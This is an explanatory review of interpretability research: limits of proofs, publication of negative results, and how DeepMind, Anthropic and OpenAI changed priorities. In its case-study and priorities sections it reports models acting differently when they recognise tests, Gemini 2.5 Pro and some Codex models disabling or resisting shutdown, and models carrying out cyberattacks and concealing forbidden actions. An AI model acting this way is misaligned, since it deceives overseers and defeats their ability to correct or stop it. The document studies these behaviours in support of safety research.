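The main obstacle that Gross and colleagues found was noise, rather than a hidden mechanism. In their models, one pattern accounts for nearly all the variation in attention, and is about 620 times stronger than the next. Describing attention by this pattern alone causes only a small error. But the pattern comes from multiplying several matrices together, which a short proof has to avoid doing. A proof that approximates each matrix separately has to allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the total error is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which makes the guarantee worthless.

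Deeper networks could make this much worse. If each layer might double the error it receives, the worst-case error after 50 layers is about 10¹⁵ times the original, even if the real errors mostly cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason why they cancel. A remainder can therefore be harmless and still prevent anyone from proving that the model is safe.

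Neural network verifiers do not yet scale to large networks, so Hadad and colleagues worked with small image classifiers, and Ladner and Althoff certified dictionaries one layer at a time.

### Estimates instead of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggested replacing worst-case proofs with guarantees about the typical case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded their project, is pursuing a version of this idea. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC describes an explanation that may be as large and as incomprehensible to people as the network itself. An algorithm would use the explanation to estimate some average property of the model's outputs, such as how often they are catastrophic.

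Interpretability could help estimate the probability of failures too rare for ordinary testing to find. Suppose a model fails only when 30 particular parts are active at once, and each is active half the time, independently of the others. Multiplying these probabilities gives a failure probability of 1 in 2³⁰, or about one in a billion. A million random tests would have a 99.9% chance of finding no failure. But the estimate is not a proof, because it could be far too low if the parts tend to be active together.

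*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows that the average output of a wide network with random weights can be estimated without running the network, and more accurately than by sampling with the same amount of computation. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC compares this result to the base case of a proof by induction, where the remaining step is to handle trained networks. Trained networks are the important case because a dangerous mechanism would come from training.

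According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC eventually plans to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. The estimator would have to stay accurate while training pushes the estimate down. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director calls the wider research programme "an ambitious bet".

### Guarantees at several scales

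*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* proposes a way to bound the effects of the parts of a network that remain unexplained. The idea comes from renormalisation, a set of methods physicists use to describe a system at different levels of detail. At each step, they combine or average out the finest details and keep the variables that still affect large-scale behaviour. For a neural network, the method would start with a set of features, a scale for ordering them from coarse to fine, and a behaviour to preserve within some tolerance ε. It would return a smaller set of features and a bound on the influence of everything left out. Ideally, it would prove that no change to the discarded details, however unlikely, could alter the behaviour by more than ε.

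Whether interpretability can guarantee that a model is safe depends on the behaviour in question. If any thousand of a million numbers between 0 and 1 change within that range, the average of the million changes by at most 0.001, so the details hardly matter. The maximum, however, could change from 0 to 1. Many safety questions are more like the maximum, because they are about whether a model will ever do something, not what it does on average.

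The proposal acknowledges a similar danger. Physicists call a variable "dangerously irrelevant" if it shrinks at larger scales but still decisively affects behaviour there. A backdoor could be the equivalent in a neural network, and an account that discarded it as a detail would be misleading.

Greenspan and the programme's other researchers plan to develop a simple model of how features combine across scales, which would serve the purpose that toy models served for superposition. They also plan to build a general tool for real networks, comparable to the sparse autoencoder but with limits on what it misses. They expect to establish rigorous limits first in toy models and under restricted conditions. They do not yet know which scales are natural for a neural network, and they accept that guarantees may be weaker in realistic settings and unattainable in some.

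## How negative results are published and received

Other researchers can learn from a failed method only if the people who tried it report the failure. Machine learning mostly rewards new methods and better benchmark scores, so the published record probably contains most of interpretability's successes and only some of its failures.

### Why failures go unreported

The Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP (2020) argued that negative results are hard to publish in most fields, and harder still in language processing because nearly everyone concentrates on improving benchmark scores. Researchers then waste time on ideas that others have already tried. Unpublished failures can also mislead readers. Suppose 20 teams test a useless method, and each test has a 5% chance of a false success. On average, one team will seem to succeed, and if only that team publishes, readers will see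 one success and no failures.

Some teams may have tried sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and given up without publishing, though nobody knows how many. In early 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues remarked that there were "surprisingly few negative results" on whether SAEs help with practical tasks. They knew of only two. In one, individual neurons separated geographical information better than SAE features did. In the other, SAEs were worse than simpler methods at making a model unlearn knowledge about bioweapons. Kantamneni and colleagues also listed three successes, but each study examined a single example, and the studies varied in how rigorously they compared SAEs with other methods.

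A weak baseline can make a failed method look successful. Kantamneni and colleagues got promising results with SAEs several times, for example when looking for flaws in datasets or combining information from several tokens. Each time, the advantage shrank or disappeared when they improved a competing method. They had wanted SAEs to win, and the preliminary results they released a few months earlier were less negative. If they had stopped at the first baseline, they could have published a positive paper in good faith.

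Researchers also have many settings to choose from, such as the size of the dictionary and the layer of the model. If ten settings are equally good and each measured score has a random error of about one point, the highest-scoring one will on average look 1.5 points better than it is. Choosing the setting on one set of data and scoring it on another removes this bias. A critic who tries ten versions of the baseline but only one of the criticized method can wrongly conclude that the method fails.

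Negative results can also take more work to defend, because readers may suspect that the experimenter used the method badly. When SAEs did poorly at detecting harmful requests, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind suspected that their SAEs had seen too little chat data. They trained new ones on conversations and fine-tuned old ones, in some cases reinitializing part of the dictionary. They also added the prompts used to train linear probes to the SAEs' training data, but none of the new versions performed as well as an ordinary linear probe.

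A list of such checks is never complete. One reader objected that Kantamneni and colleagues had used the same layer for every task, although an SAE might isolate some concepts more easily at other layers. The objection is fair, especially since they chose that layer because the baselines did best there. But testing every method on every layer would have multiplied the work, and a critic could then have asked about something else.

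Much of the evidence about these incentives is anecdotal. In *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that they rely partly on stories and personal experience because peer-reviewed evidence is scarce. In one story, a researcher found that a new training algorithm had beaten a badly tuned competitor, but reported this only on Twitter, saying that the field would not value a paper about it.

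### What pre-registration adds

Researchers pre-register a study by publishing a dated hypothesis and analysis plan before they see the results. They can still run other analyses, but readers can tell which ones were planned. In a stricter version, the registered report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the results. This removes the incentive to find a positive result and much of the freedom to manufacture one.

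The best evidence on how often negative results are hidden comes from other fields. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Of 30 trials published before 2000, when registering trials in advance became standard, 17 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. Only 2 of the 25 later trials did. In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Scheel, Schijen and Lakens found that 96% of ordinary psychology papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of registered reports, which journals accept before the results are known. Neither comparison isolates the effect of registration, because medical treatment improved over the same period and psychologists may choose registered reports for riskier ideas. But the differences are large enough to suggest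 that ordinary publication hides many negative results.

Pre-registration is unusual in interpretability, though Mahale used it in the study of how analysts' choices affect circuits in GPT-2 small. It is also easier to evade than in medicine. A clinical trial takes years, while many interpretability experiments take hours on models anyone can download, so a researcher could run one first and register the plan afterwards. A plan also doesn't guarantee a good baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues found some of their strongest baselines only after seeing SAEs do well, and a plan written at the start might have left those out.

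### Workshops and forum posts

Workshops have welcomed negative results for years. The best-known series, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" (ICBINB), promotes the idea that there is "more to machine learning research than tables with bold numbers" (ICBINB, 2026). In 2020, it preferred papers that explained why a method had failed, but did not require an explanation if the failure was of interest to others. The series continues, and NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has accepted an edition on failures of AI in biology for its December meeting (NeurIPS, 2026).

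Interpretability researchers have similar outlets. *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* (2024), which announced the field's first academic workshop, invited negative results alongside software and position papers. BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* (2026) announced a special track for repeating established interpretability results, partly because some popular methods give plausible explanations even of random networks. The call asks for random baselines and measures of effect size, and acknowledges that replications are "typically challenging to publish". The track limits papers to six pages, which leaves little room for the checks needed to make a negative result convincing.

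Laboratories can also publish informally. Smith and colleagues at DeepMind posted their SAE results on a forum as "snippets" that they did not consider a good fit for a paper. This let them include unresolved questions and opinions that reviewers might have asked them to cut. A forum moderator featured the post, praising it for reporting negative results and for being careful about how far the results had changed the team's views.

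The drawback is that nobody has to check a post before it appears. Schaeffer and colleagues call criticism on blogs and social media "digital frontier justice" and warn that an author's following can matter more than the evidence. The discussion of the DeepMind post was much better, and several researchers explained in detail what they thought the results showed. But part of it took place on X, and that part is easy to find today because one participant, Marks, copied it to the forum.

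### The proposal for a refutations track

Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a conference track for critiques, to make criticism more prominent. The largest machine learning conferences generally cannot force researchers to withdraw a flawed paper, and they have no standard way to attach corrections. Reviewers may have little interest in a critique of work they do not know, or may be connected to the people it criticises. The track would therefore have its own review standards, link each critique to the original paper and involve the original researchers in the process.

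Conferences sometimes accept critical papers and give them awards. One award-winning paper found that many apparent advances in reinforcement learning, reported in over 16 prominent publications, were not improvements, but it appeared up to six years after the work it criticised. Schaeffer and colleagues also consider the risk that a refutation might be wrong. In one case, critics reported that a defence against manipulated images did not work, then found errors in their own experiments and revised their claims.

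NeurIPS published the proposal among its position papers in 2025. In 2026 the conference made two related changes but did not create a track with that name. Neither announcement mentions the proposal, so it may not have influenced the changes.

In April, NeurIPS (2026) began letting researchers label main-conference submissions as "Negative Results". Its examples of such papers are a proof that several definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once, and a largely experimental paper showing that existing theories could not explain why neural networks generalise. Under the reviewer guidelines, a paper must do more than report a failed experiment. It must analyse the failure, contradict a widely held belief and change how researchers approach an important question, but it does not have to offer a solution.

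If negative results must be surprising, they also need to meet a high standard of evidence. Suppose researchers test 100 popular beliefs, of which 90 are true. If their tests wrongly contradict 5% of the true beliefs and correctly contradict 80% of the false ones, they will produce about 4.5 mistaken refutations and 8 correct ones. More than a third of the surprising results would then be wrong. Also, once a few papers have shown that SAEs perform worse than hoped, another failure no longer counts as surprising, even if it concerns a task that matters more.

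The other change made the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018, an official part of the conference. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026) acknowledges that the field's emphasis on novelty gives researchers little reason to repeat published work, and promises to value failures to reproduce a result as highly as confirmations. Papers must first pass review at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

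MLRC (2026) lists 16 accepted papers for presentation in Sydney on 10 December 2026. At least four re-examine interpretability methods, including one based on SAEs. Schaeffer and colleagues also won an award there for a critique of min-p sampling, a way of choosing a language model's next word. They had used that critique as their example of what a refutations track could publish.

These changes still leave out careful reports that a new idea failed for unknown reasons. Such a report would not qualify as a "Negative Results" paper, and it would not reproduce a published claim, so workshops and forums remain the natural place for it.

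Repeating published work may soon take much less work for researchers. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) gives instructions to AI coding agents that are trying to reproduce the main claims of every paper at ICML, another large conference. Agents could catch missing code and wrong numbers this way, but a reproducible result can still depend on a weak baseline.

### The dispute over attention

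A negative result about attention weights started a dispute in 2019 and drew a published rebuttal. Attention weights determine how much each word contributes to a model's summary of a text. Because the weights are positive and add up to 1, many researchers displayed them as an explanation of which words had mattered.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) challenged the idea that attention weights explain a model's predictions. They mainly studied recurrent networks with a single attention layer, on tasks such as classifying film reviews. The weights often agreed poorly with other measures of a word's importance, including the effect of deleting it. They could also often find very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged.

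Different weights can produce the same summary. If two words have the representations h₁ and h₂ and the weights a₁ and a₂, the summary is a₁h₁ + a₂h₂. A recurrent network mixes information from neighbouring words, so h₁ and h₂ may be nearly equal. If both are 1, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give the same summary as weights of 0.1 and 0.9, although the first pair suggests that the first word mattered more and the second pair suggests that the second word did.

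Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text while leaving the rest of the network alone, so no trained model might ever produce those weights. They also argued that finding a second explanation does not prove the first one wrong. Their experiments tested these points in several ways:

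- They fixed all the weights at equal values. On some datasets the model did about as well as before, which meant that it did not need attention there and those datasets were a poor test.
- They trained whole models to make the same predictions with different attention. This was possible, but harder than altering the weights one text at a time.
- They gave the original weights to a simpler network that read each word without its context. This network did better with them than with equal weights or with weights from the models trained to differ.

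The last experiment is good evidence that attention weights contain information about which words matter, but it does not show that they describe how the original model reached its decision. Jain and Wallace's main finding therefore still holds in a narrower form, which is that attention weights alone are not enough to establish why a model made a prediction.

No single experiment settled the dispute, and researchers divided it into narrower questions. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged people to separate whether an explanation is convincing from whether it is faithful, and to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The Elephant in the Interpretability Room*, argued that anyone who wants to know which inputs mattered should use methods designed to measure that. In 2022, a survey by Bibal and colleagues,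 *Is Attention Explanation?*, still treated the debate as open. The rebuttal improved the field's tests and definitions, but readers could learn almost nothing about either paper's findings from the two titles alone.

### How theorems and experiments are taken up

The circuit-hardness theorems and the DeepMind post prompted different kinds of response. Adolfi and colleagues presented the theorems at the ICLR conference in April 2025, about six months after releasing them as a preprint. Readers can check a proof without repeating an experiment, so the remaining question is whether the result matters for trained networks. Some later work has been constructive. Hadad and colleagues, for instance, placed the paper's quasi-minimal circuits within a wider set of guarantees and looked for ways to certify stronger ones.

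The DeepMind post immediately started an argument about what people should work on. It compared two tools that researchers could choose between right away, whereas the theorems explained why the usual search methods might fall short but left them in use. The post also came from a team that had invested heavily in SAEs, so its disappointment was harder to dismiss as hostility. However, these are only two examples, and people may discuss a conference paper in private, whereas discussion on a forum is visible.

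Citation counts are a poor measure of whether a correction has worked, but they do show that a correction can remain far less visible than the claim it corrects. Schaeffer and colleagues report that a peer-reviewed critique of a well-known paper on adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool a model, had 2% as many citations as the original. They also cite Doc2Vec, a method for representing documents, whose paper had nearly 14,000 citations even though one of its two authors had said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible. Many of the Doc2Vec citations may come from people who used the method successfully or merely mentioned it.

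### Reading too much into a failure

Readers draw larger conclusions from some negative results than the evidence supports. Smith and colleagues tried to prevent this by writing that they were not committed to giving up on SAEs and expected them to remain helpful for investigating puzzling behaviour. They also warned that it is extremely hard to distinguish fundamental flaws from fixable ones, and that no one should change their mind very much because of a single negative result.

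Even so, the experiment on harmful requests attracted more attention than the researchers thought it deserved. Nanda explained that he had lost confidence because of several failed applications and a growing list of technical problems, and that this experiment was only part of the reason. He found it awkward to announce a broad change of view together with one of the results behind it. Members of his team also disagreed about how much weight to give that result.

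Marks thought some readers were putting the blame in the wrong place, and were too hard on SAEs and too easy on the alternatives. If a simple method that ignores a model's internals beats an SAE, the task may not need interpretability, which is bad news for the whole field and not just for SAEs. But if researchers find a flaw in a dataset by studying what a linear probe responds to, they are still using interpretability, so the credit only moves from one interpretability tool to another.

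How much a result should change someone's mind also depends on what they believed before. Marks had always treated SAEs as a sophisticated way to group activations, so he saw little reason to revise his opinion. He accepted that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's features had much more to reconsider.

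## How laboratories changed their research after negative results

In 2023, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic hoped to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. Olah wrote in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023) that Anthropic's team was trying to lay the foundations for this, mainly by solving the problem of superposition. By the end of 2026, both teams had prioritized more immediate safety problems, while some researchers at OpenAI still defended the original aim.

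### DeepMind steps back from sparse autoencoders

In March 2025, DeepMind's team announced that it would do less basic research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which had just performed worse than linear probes at detecting harmful requests. Smith and colleagues had chosen that task to test whether SAEs deserved further research. They reasoned that if SAEs might one day reveal whether a model is faking good behaviour, they should already make something new possible. They wanted a task with a measurable result that mattered to people outside interpretability, and on which SAEs had a realistic chance of outperforming other methods.

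This result was only one reason the team changed course. Other researchers had reported failures at steering and unlearning, and most of the clear successes involved unusual or artificial tasks. Smith and colleagues argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks on which they beat other methods. They suspected that the field had invested too much in SAEs. They planned to compare models before and after extra training, study models that researchers had trained to deceive, and interpret models that reason at length before answering. They would consider returning to SAEs if someone made significant progress on the method's main flaws.

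The argument depends on how well researchers searched for suitable tasks, and Marks thought they had chosen badly. But he argued that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, even a rough, incomplete version should be useful already.

### Pragmatic interpretability

DeepMind's doubts soon extended beyond SAEs. In 2025, Wiblin interviewed Neel Nanda for 80,000 Hours and reported that Nanda considered the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead". On 1 December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, in which it dropped the goal of complete reverse-engineering.

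A focused project in the new style starts from a "North Star", a problem whose solution would help make artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) safe. The systems that matter most do not exist yet, so researchers choose a proxy task, an experiment on today's models with an objective result. If the North Star is to stop future models from behaving differently during tests, the proxy task could be to suppress this behaviour in a current model. Proxy tasks can also measure understanding, as in Anthropic's auditing game, where teams looked for a model's hidden objective.

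The team's emphasis on proxy tasks came from its experience with SAEs. In early 2024, it tried to make SAEs reproduce activations more accurately. Their accuracy improved, but nobody knew how small the error had to be before an SAE became useful. As Nanda explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team learned much more once it asked what SAEs could do, and found that they mainly suggested unexpected hypotheses.

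Success on a proxy task can still be misleading. DeepMind's example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss every case of strategic deception. The team therefore advises researchers to keep looking for ways their task differs from the real problem.

It also recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, linear probes, steering and reading the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers). Researchers should develop something more complicated only if these fail. For exploration without a definite task, the team suggests a time limit, typically two weeks. Researchers should then look for a task that can confirm what they have found, and usually move on if there isn't one.

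### The case studies

DeepMind's main example came from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its existing tests for misaligned behaviour and found a rate of 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Lindsey's team took the difference between the model's activations on a single pair of prompts, one about being tested and one about talking to a real user. Subtracting this vector while the model ran raised the rate of misaligned behaviour to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this vector.

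The vector might also have contained something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. DeepMind doubts this happened but thinks it is important to check. The case is good evidence that partial understanding can be useful, but weaker evidence against ambitious research in general, because DeepMind chose it as an unusually clear illustration of views it already held.

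DeepMind's researchers investigated another behaviour without using the model's activations. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before it had finished them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. Its chain of thought suggested that this apparent self-preservation came from confusion over two instructions it could not both follow. When the researchers added that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied. This explanation may not hold for every model. In follow-up tests by the research group Palisade, some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

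A third project, which DeepMind's team supervised, examined what a model learns when developers train it to reason at length. The trained model differed from the original mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where it went back over its work. The researchers then had the original model write the text and used the trained model only to decide when to go back. Together they recovered a substantial part of the trained model's performance. The original model therefore already had much of the ability, and training taught it when to use that ability.

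### DeepMind's reasons

Part of the reason for the change was that models had become more interesting to study. Before 2025, researchers could mostly only theorise about models that recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. The rest was disappointment with the older goal. DeepMind listed several obstacles to complete reverse-engineering besides superposition:

- SAEs leave errors that show no sign of disappearing. Larger dictionaries find concepts that smaller ones had missed, so the errors are not just noise.
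- Networks can compensate when researchers remove a component, which complicates ablation.
- Models now write long chains of thought, choose words partly at random and use outside tools. An explanation of how a model produces one word covers only a small part of this process.
- Methods for building models that are easier to interpret show no sign of becoming cheap enough for the most capable systems.

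In a companion post, Google DeepMind described interpretability as good for qualitative insights but weak on completeness and precision. It therefore chose goals that do not need complete explanations, and it calls its aim "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". For example, if a model puts a security flaw into important code, investigators should be able to find out whether it was scheming or confused. This requires evidence about one event, whereas proving a model aligned means ruling out every possible failure.

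### Anthropic changes its priorities

Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the team had aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but over the previous year had moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team still does basic research on how models think and generalise.

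Reading what a model writes may become a less reliable way to catch bad behaviour. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than the company's earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If more reasoning takes place inside the network, developers will need tools that inspect activations directly.

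Another reason was the growing number of incidents to investigate. Claude and other systems had carried out cyberattacks on real targets and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Explaining such an incident often requires knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or which part of its situation influenced the decision. According to Sina (新浪网) in *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese account of the announcement, the team looks for causes by changing the context, running the model again, analysing its activations and trying to locate the components involved. AI research agents have made some early progress in finding components related to alignment.

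Lindsey also reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its activations into text is proving practical. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production, but the team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They could still be valuable as a second line if they catch problems that reading the chain of thought misses.

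### Translating activations into text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one way to do this. It uses two copies of the model under study:

1. The first copy receives an activation and writes a description of it.
2. The second copy receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.
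3. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original.

The description replaces an SAE's list of dictionary items, which someone would still have to label. Kantamneni, who had earlier found that SAEs performed poorly in tests, was one of the lead researchers on the new method.

Anthropic used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In its descriptions, the researchers found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and they supported these findings with independent methods. They also tried it on a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the tool outperformed the baselines and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. This is an advance on the earlier auditing game, where searching the training data was a good alternative to SAEs.

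However, training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or even understandable. The two copies could in principle develop a code in which phrases mean something different from what a human reader would assume. Like the SAE objective, this objective hardly penalises leaving out a small part of the activation, such as a weak signal that the model might be in a test, even if that part determines how the model behaves.

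Karvonen and colleagues found no benefit from using such tools to predict a model's behaviour. The tools may be more useful in audits, because an auditor can use a description as a lead and check it in other ways.

The J-lens, which Shone and Dunlap used to read neurons, is a simpler tool that lists concepts instead of writing sentences. It estimates how small changes in a layer's activations affect the model's later output, averaging over many positions in text, some of which give very noisy estimates. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by grouping similar activations, making a separate estimate for each group and mostly discarding the groups that gave poor results. The new version was better at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, though they present this as an early result.

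### OpenAI's sparse circuits

Researchers can train networks that are easier to explain instead of trying to explain existing ones. In November 2025, Leo Gao and other researchers at OpenAI described small language models in which most of the weights are exactly zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. For example, two fully connected layers of 1,000 neurons have a million weights between them. If only one weight in a thousand were nonzero, each neuron in the second layer would have an average of one input.

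One of these models, trained on Python code, had to end quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that began it, single or double. Two early neurons detected the quotation mark and its kind. A later attention head found the opening mark and copied its kind to the end of the text, where the model predicted the matching mark. The researchers isolated circuits like this by removing everything that a task did not need. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

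The main drawback is that the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models with similar abilities, which supports DeepMind's doubts about how much computation the approach requires. Readability can sometimes require almost no extra computation, though, as it did when Cammarata retrained an image classifier with ordinary architectural improvements. Keeping larger sparse models readable was also difficult. The researchers tried using sparse models to explain existing networks, but had only preliminary results.

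The worst-case theorems also apply to networks with sparse weights, since the network that Adolfi and colleagues built from a party's guest list is sparse when there are many guests. Still, the sparse models give some evidence that circuits can be easier to find in networks trained for this purpose.

According to The Information, OpenAI also held talks with another company, Goodfire, in 2026, during which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work on readable neurons. His interest suggests that hopeful results, as well as disappointing ones, can influence a laboratory's plans.

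### The case for staying ambitious

Four days after DeepMind's announcement, Gao (2025) wrote in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that reports of the ambitious programme's death had been "greatly exaggerated". The post gave Gao's personal opinion, not that of OpenAI's interpretability team. Gao pointed to progress in finding circuits that are simpler and more rigorously faithful, including the work on sparse models.

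Gao gives two reasons for wanting to understand mechanisms. First, it makes it much easier to work out what is going on, as a debugger does for a programmer who would otherwise have to print one value at a time. This would be especially useful if a scheming model and an honest one behaved identically. Second, future systems may differ greatly from current ones, and someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to know when it will stop working.

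These are good reasons to want a full explanation, but they do not show that one is achievable for a large model. The second reason also applies to pragmatic research. The vector that revealed Claude Sonnet 4.5's misaligned behaviour worked well, but unless researchers better understand what it changed, they cannot be confident that the method will work on a later model.

DeepMind describes the ambitious aim as one bet among several, but wants to judge ambitious research by the same standard as other work, which is whether it helps with practical tasks. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to this way of measuring progress and calls the approach "quietly broken". Another critic, commenting on DeepMind's post, argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their discoveries would change the world. On this view, asking researchers for a plan that produces results within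 ten years steers them away from the most important discoveries.

Some evidence suggests that research driven by curiosity can be useful in unexpected ways. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* notes that the discovery of induction heads, the attention heads that continue A B C A B with C, led to better designs for another kind of language model. But people remember examples like Newton and Darwin because their curiosity succeeded, so these examples do not show how often similar research leads nowhere. DeepMind accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and members of its team disagree about how much of it to do. DeepMind argues that the field already does more than enough, because many researchers enjoy this kind of work most.

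Lindsey's team has combined the two approaches. According to DeepMind, the team starts with an interesting question, experiments freely until it finds something, and often uses an objective task only as a final check. In one project, the researchers started by asking what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is, and spent a month or two without a definite goal. They eventually found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to represent the character, and could then test whether strengthening it made the model harder to jailbreak. DeepMind considers the team unusually successful at this, but thinks the team's early access to new models and unpublished training data makes such exploration less risky than it would be for most researchers.

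### How little the theorems mattered

Impossibility theorems played little part in these decisions. In its posts, DeepMind cites failed tests, practical obstacles and new opportunities, but not the theorems about short explanations or the hardness of finding circuits. Failed tests were its main reason in March 2025, while in its December announcement it gave more weight to what researchers could now study. Lindsey mainly cites urgent needs and useful new tools. Gao and other researchers at OpenAI responded to the difficulty of explaining ordinary networks by training networks differently.

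Part of the reason is that Sutter and colleagues published their proof about alignment maps after DeepMind had reduced its work on SAEs. The theorems also don't rule out the partial explanations that the laboratories now want.

DeepMind's team concluded from experience that a network has some readable structure that drives most of its behaviour, along with a long tail of messy special cases that also affect performance. The team is willing to study the readable structure and either ignore the special cases or try to limit their effects. This is consistent with the complexity gap theorem, by which a sufficiently short explanation must be wrong somewhere, but the team could not have used the theorem to predict how much useful behaviour the readable structure would explain.

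### Too early or too late

Critics have accused the field both of giving up on full understanding too early and of changing course too late. The best evidence for the first charge is the recent work on neurons, Cammarata's essay and the studies by Shone and Dunlap, which appeared in the last few months of 2026, when both laboratories had already changed their priorities. DeepMind had stepped back from SAEs only about 17 months after Anthropic published its first major results with them. If individual neurons turn out to explain much of what a model does, the teams may have mistaken the limits of SAEs for the limits of the whole programme.

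But the laboratories did not rule out that approach. Shone and Dunlap worked in a programme run by Anthropic, and they tested neurons on detection, steering and audits, the kind of tests DeepMind recommends. Their results make the ambitious aim more plausible but don't show that the practical tests were a mistake.

Hendrycks makes the opposite complaint, that the outcome was foreseeable and the field should ask why one approach dominated for so long. He had been sceptical of mechanistic interpretability for years, and says this is why he left it out of a 2021 list of unsolved safety problems. Researchers may have lost considerable time, since the field had grown from a handful of people to hundreds in about five years.

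DeepMind's own account partly supports this complaint. The team says it made significant tactical errors in 2024 and would have progressed much faster if it had tested SAEs on practical tasks from the start. Linear probes already existed, so the team could have compared them with SAEs a year earlier. However, this shows only that the team was slow to test a promising tool. Those tests could not have established in 2021 or 2023 that full understanding was out of reach.

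The criticism that laboratories acted late is therefore well supported for SAEs. Whether they gave up early depends on research that is still under way. DeepMind has said it would welcome a highly complex method from ambitious reverse-engineering if the method demonstrably worked on an important task.
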